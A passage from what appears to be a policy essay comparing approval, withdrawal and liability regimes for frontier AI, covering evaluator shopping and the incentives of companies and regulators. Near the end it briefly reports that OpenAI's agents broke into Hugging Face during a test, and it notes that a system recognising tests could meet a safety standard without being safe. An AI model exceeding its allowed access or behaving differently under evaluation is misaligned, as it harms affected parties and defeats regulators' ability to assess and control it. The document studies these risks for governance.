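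But the company would gain $75 million per model from a panel that cleared everything, so it would look for lenient reviewers. Such a rule works only if the company can't choose its evaluators or make their pay depend on the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A certificate that any company can buy would do that, because it would help the company defend itself after an accident.

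### Approval, withdrawal or liability

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani compare three ways of controlling a product that may harm others. In their model, a planner launches the product once the evidence is good enough and withdraws it if later evidence turns bad. Testing costs money and delays the benefits, while learning from use exposes people to the harm. A company that bears only part of that harm will launch too readily and withdraw too late.

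Approval lets a regulator set the standard of evidence for a launch. Withdrawal lets the regulator remove the product later. Under liability, the company makes both decisions but pays for the harm.

Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm and also collects most of the benefits. In the release decision, a company that paid for all the harm would value the panel at $24 million and act on its flags without a regulator's order. A company with only $200 million to lose can pay for at most a third of the $600 million. It would ignore the flags, because they change its decision only if it bears at least 43% of the harm. Liability can also make a company too cautious. If users keep much of the benefit but the company pays for all the harm, it may abandon a product that is worth having.

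Withdrawal works well for a product whose faults show up quickly and do little damage before then. In the release decision, the panel's veto added no value when monitoring could end the harm within about four months, but it was valuable when discovery took eight months. Requiring approval before release is therefore better when the harm comes early, can't be undone, or exceeds what the company could pay. But it also delays good products, and a company that faces a very high standard may give up before it finishes testing.

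A regulator can combine the three, as the SAFE AI Act draft does by adding liability to a power to block models. This makes sense for AI because a fault that evaluators miss would still cost the company money, so the company has a reason to keep looking for faults after approval.

The comparison also needs some additions before it can be applied to AI. In the model, a single product is good or bad from the start, but a developer may change its AI system every few weeks, leaving the regulator with evidence about an old version. Harm in the model begins at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any approval or withdrawal rule for products would have applied. A regulator can't withdraw an AI system's weights once a company has published them. A system that recognises tests could meet a standard of evidence without being safe.

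The regulator also bears only part of the consequences of her decisions. The public will blame her for a disaster that she approved, but few people will ever hear of a useful model that she delayed, so her incentives leave out the benefits of approval.
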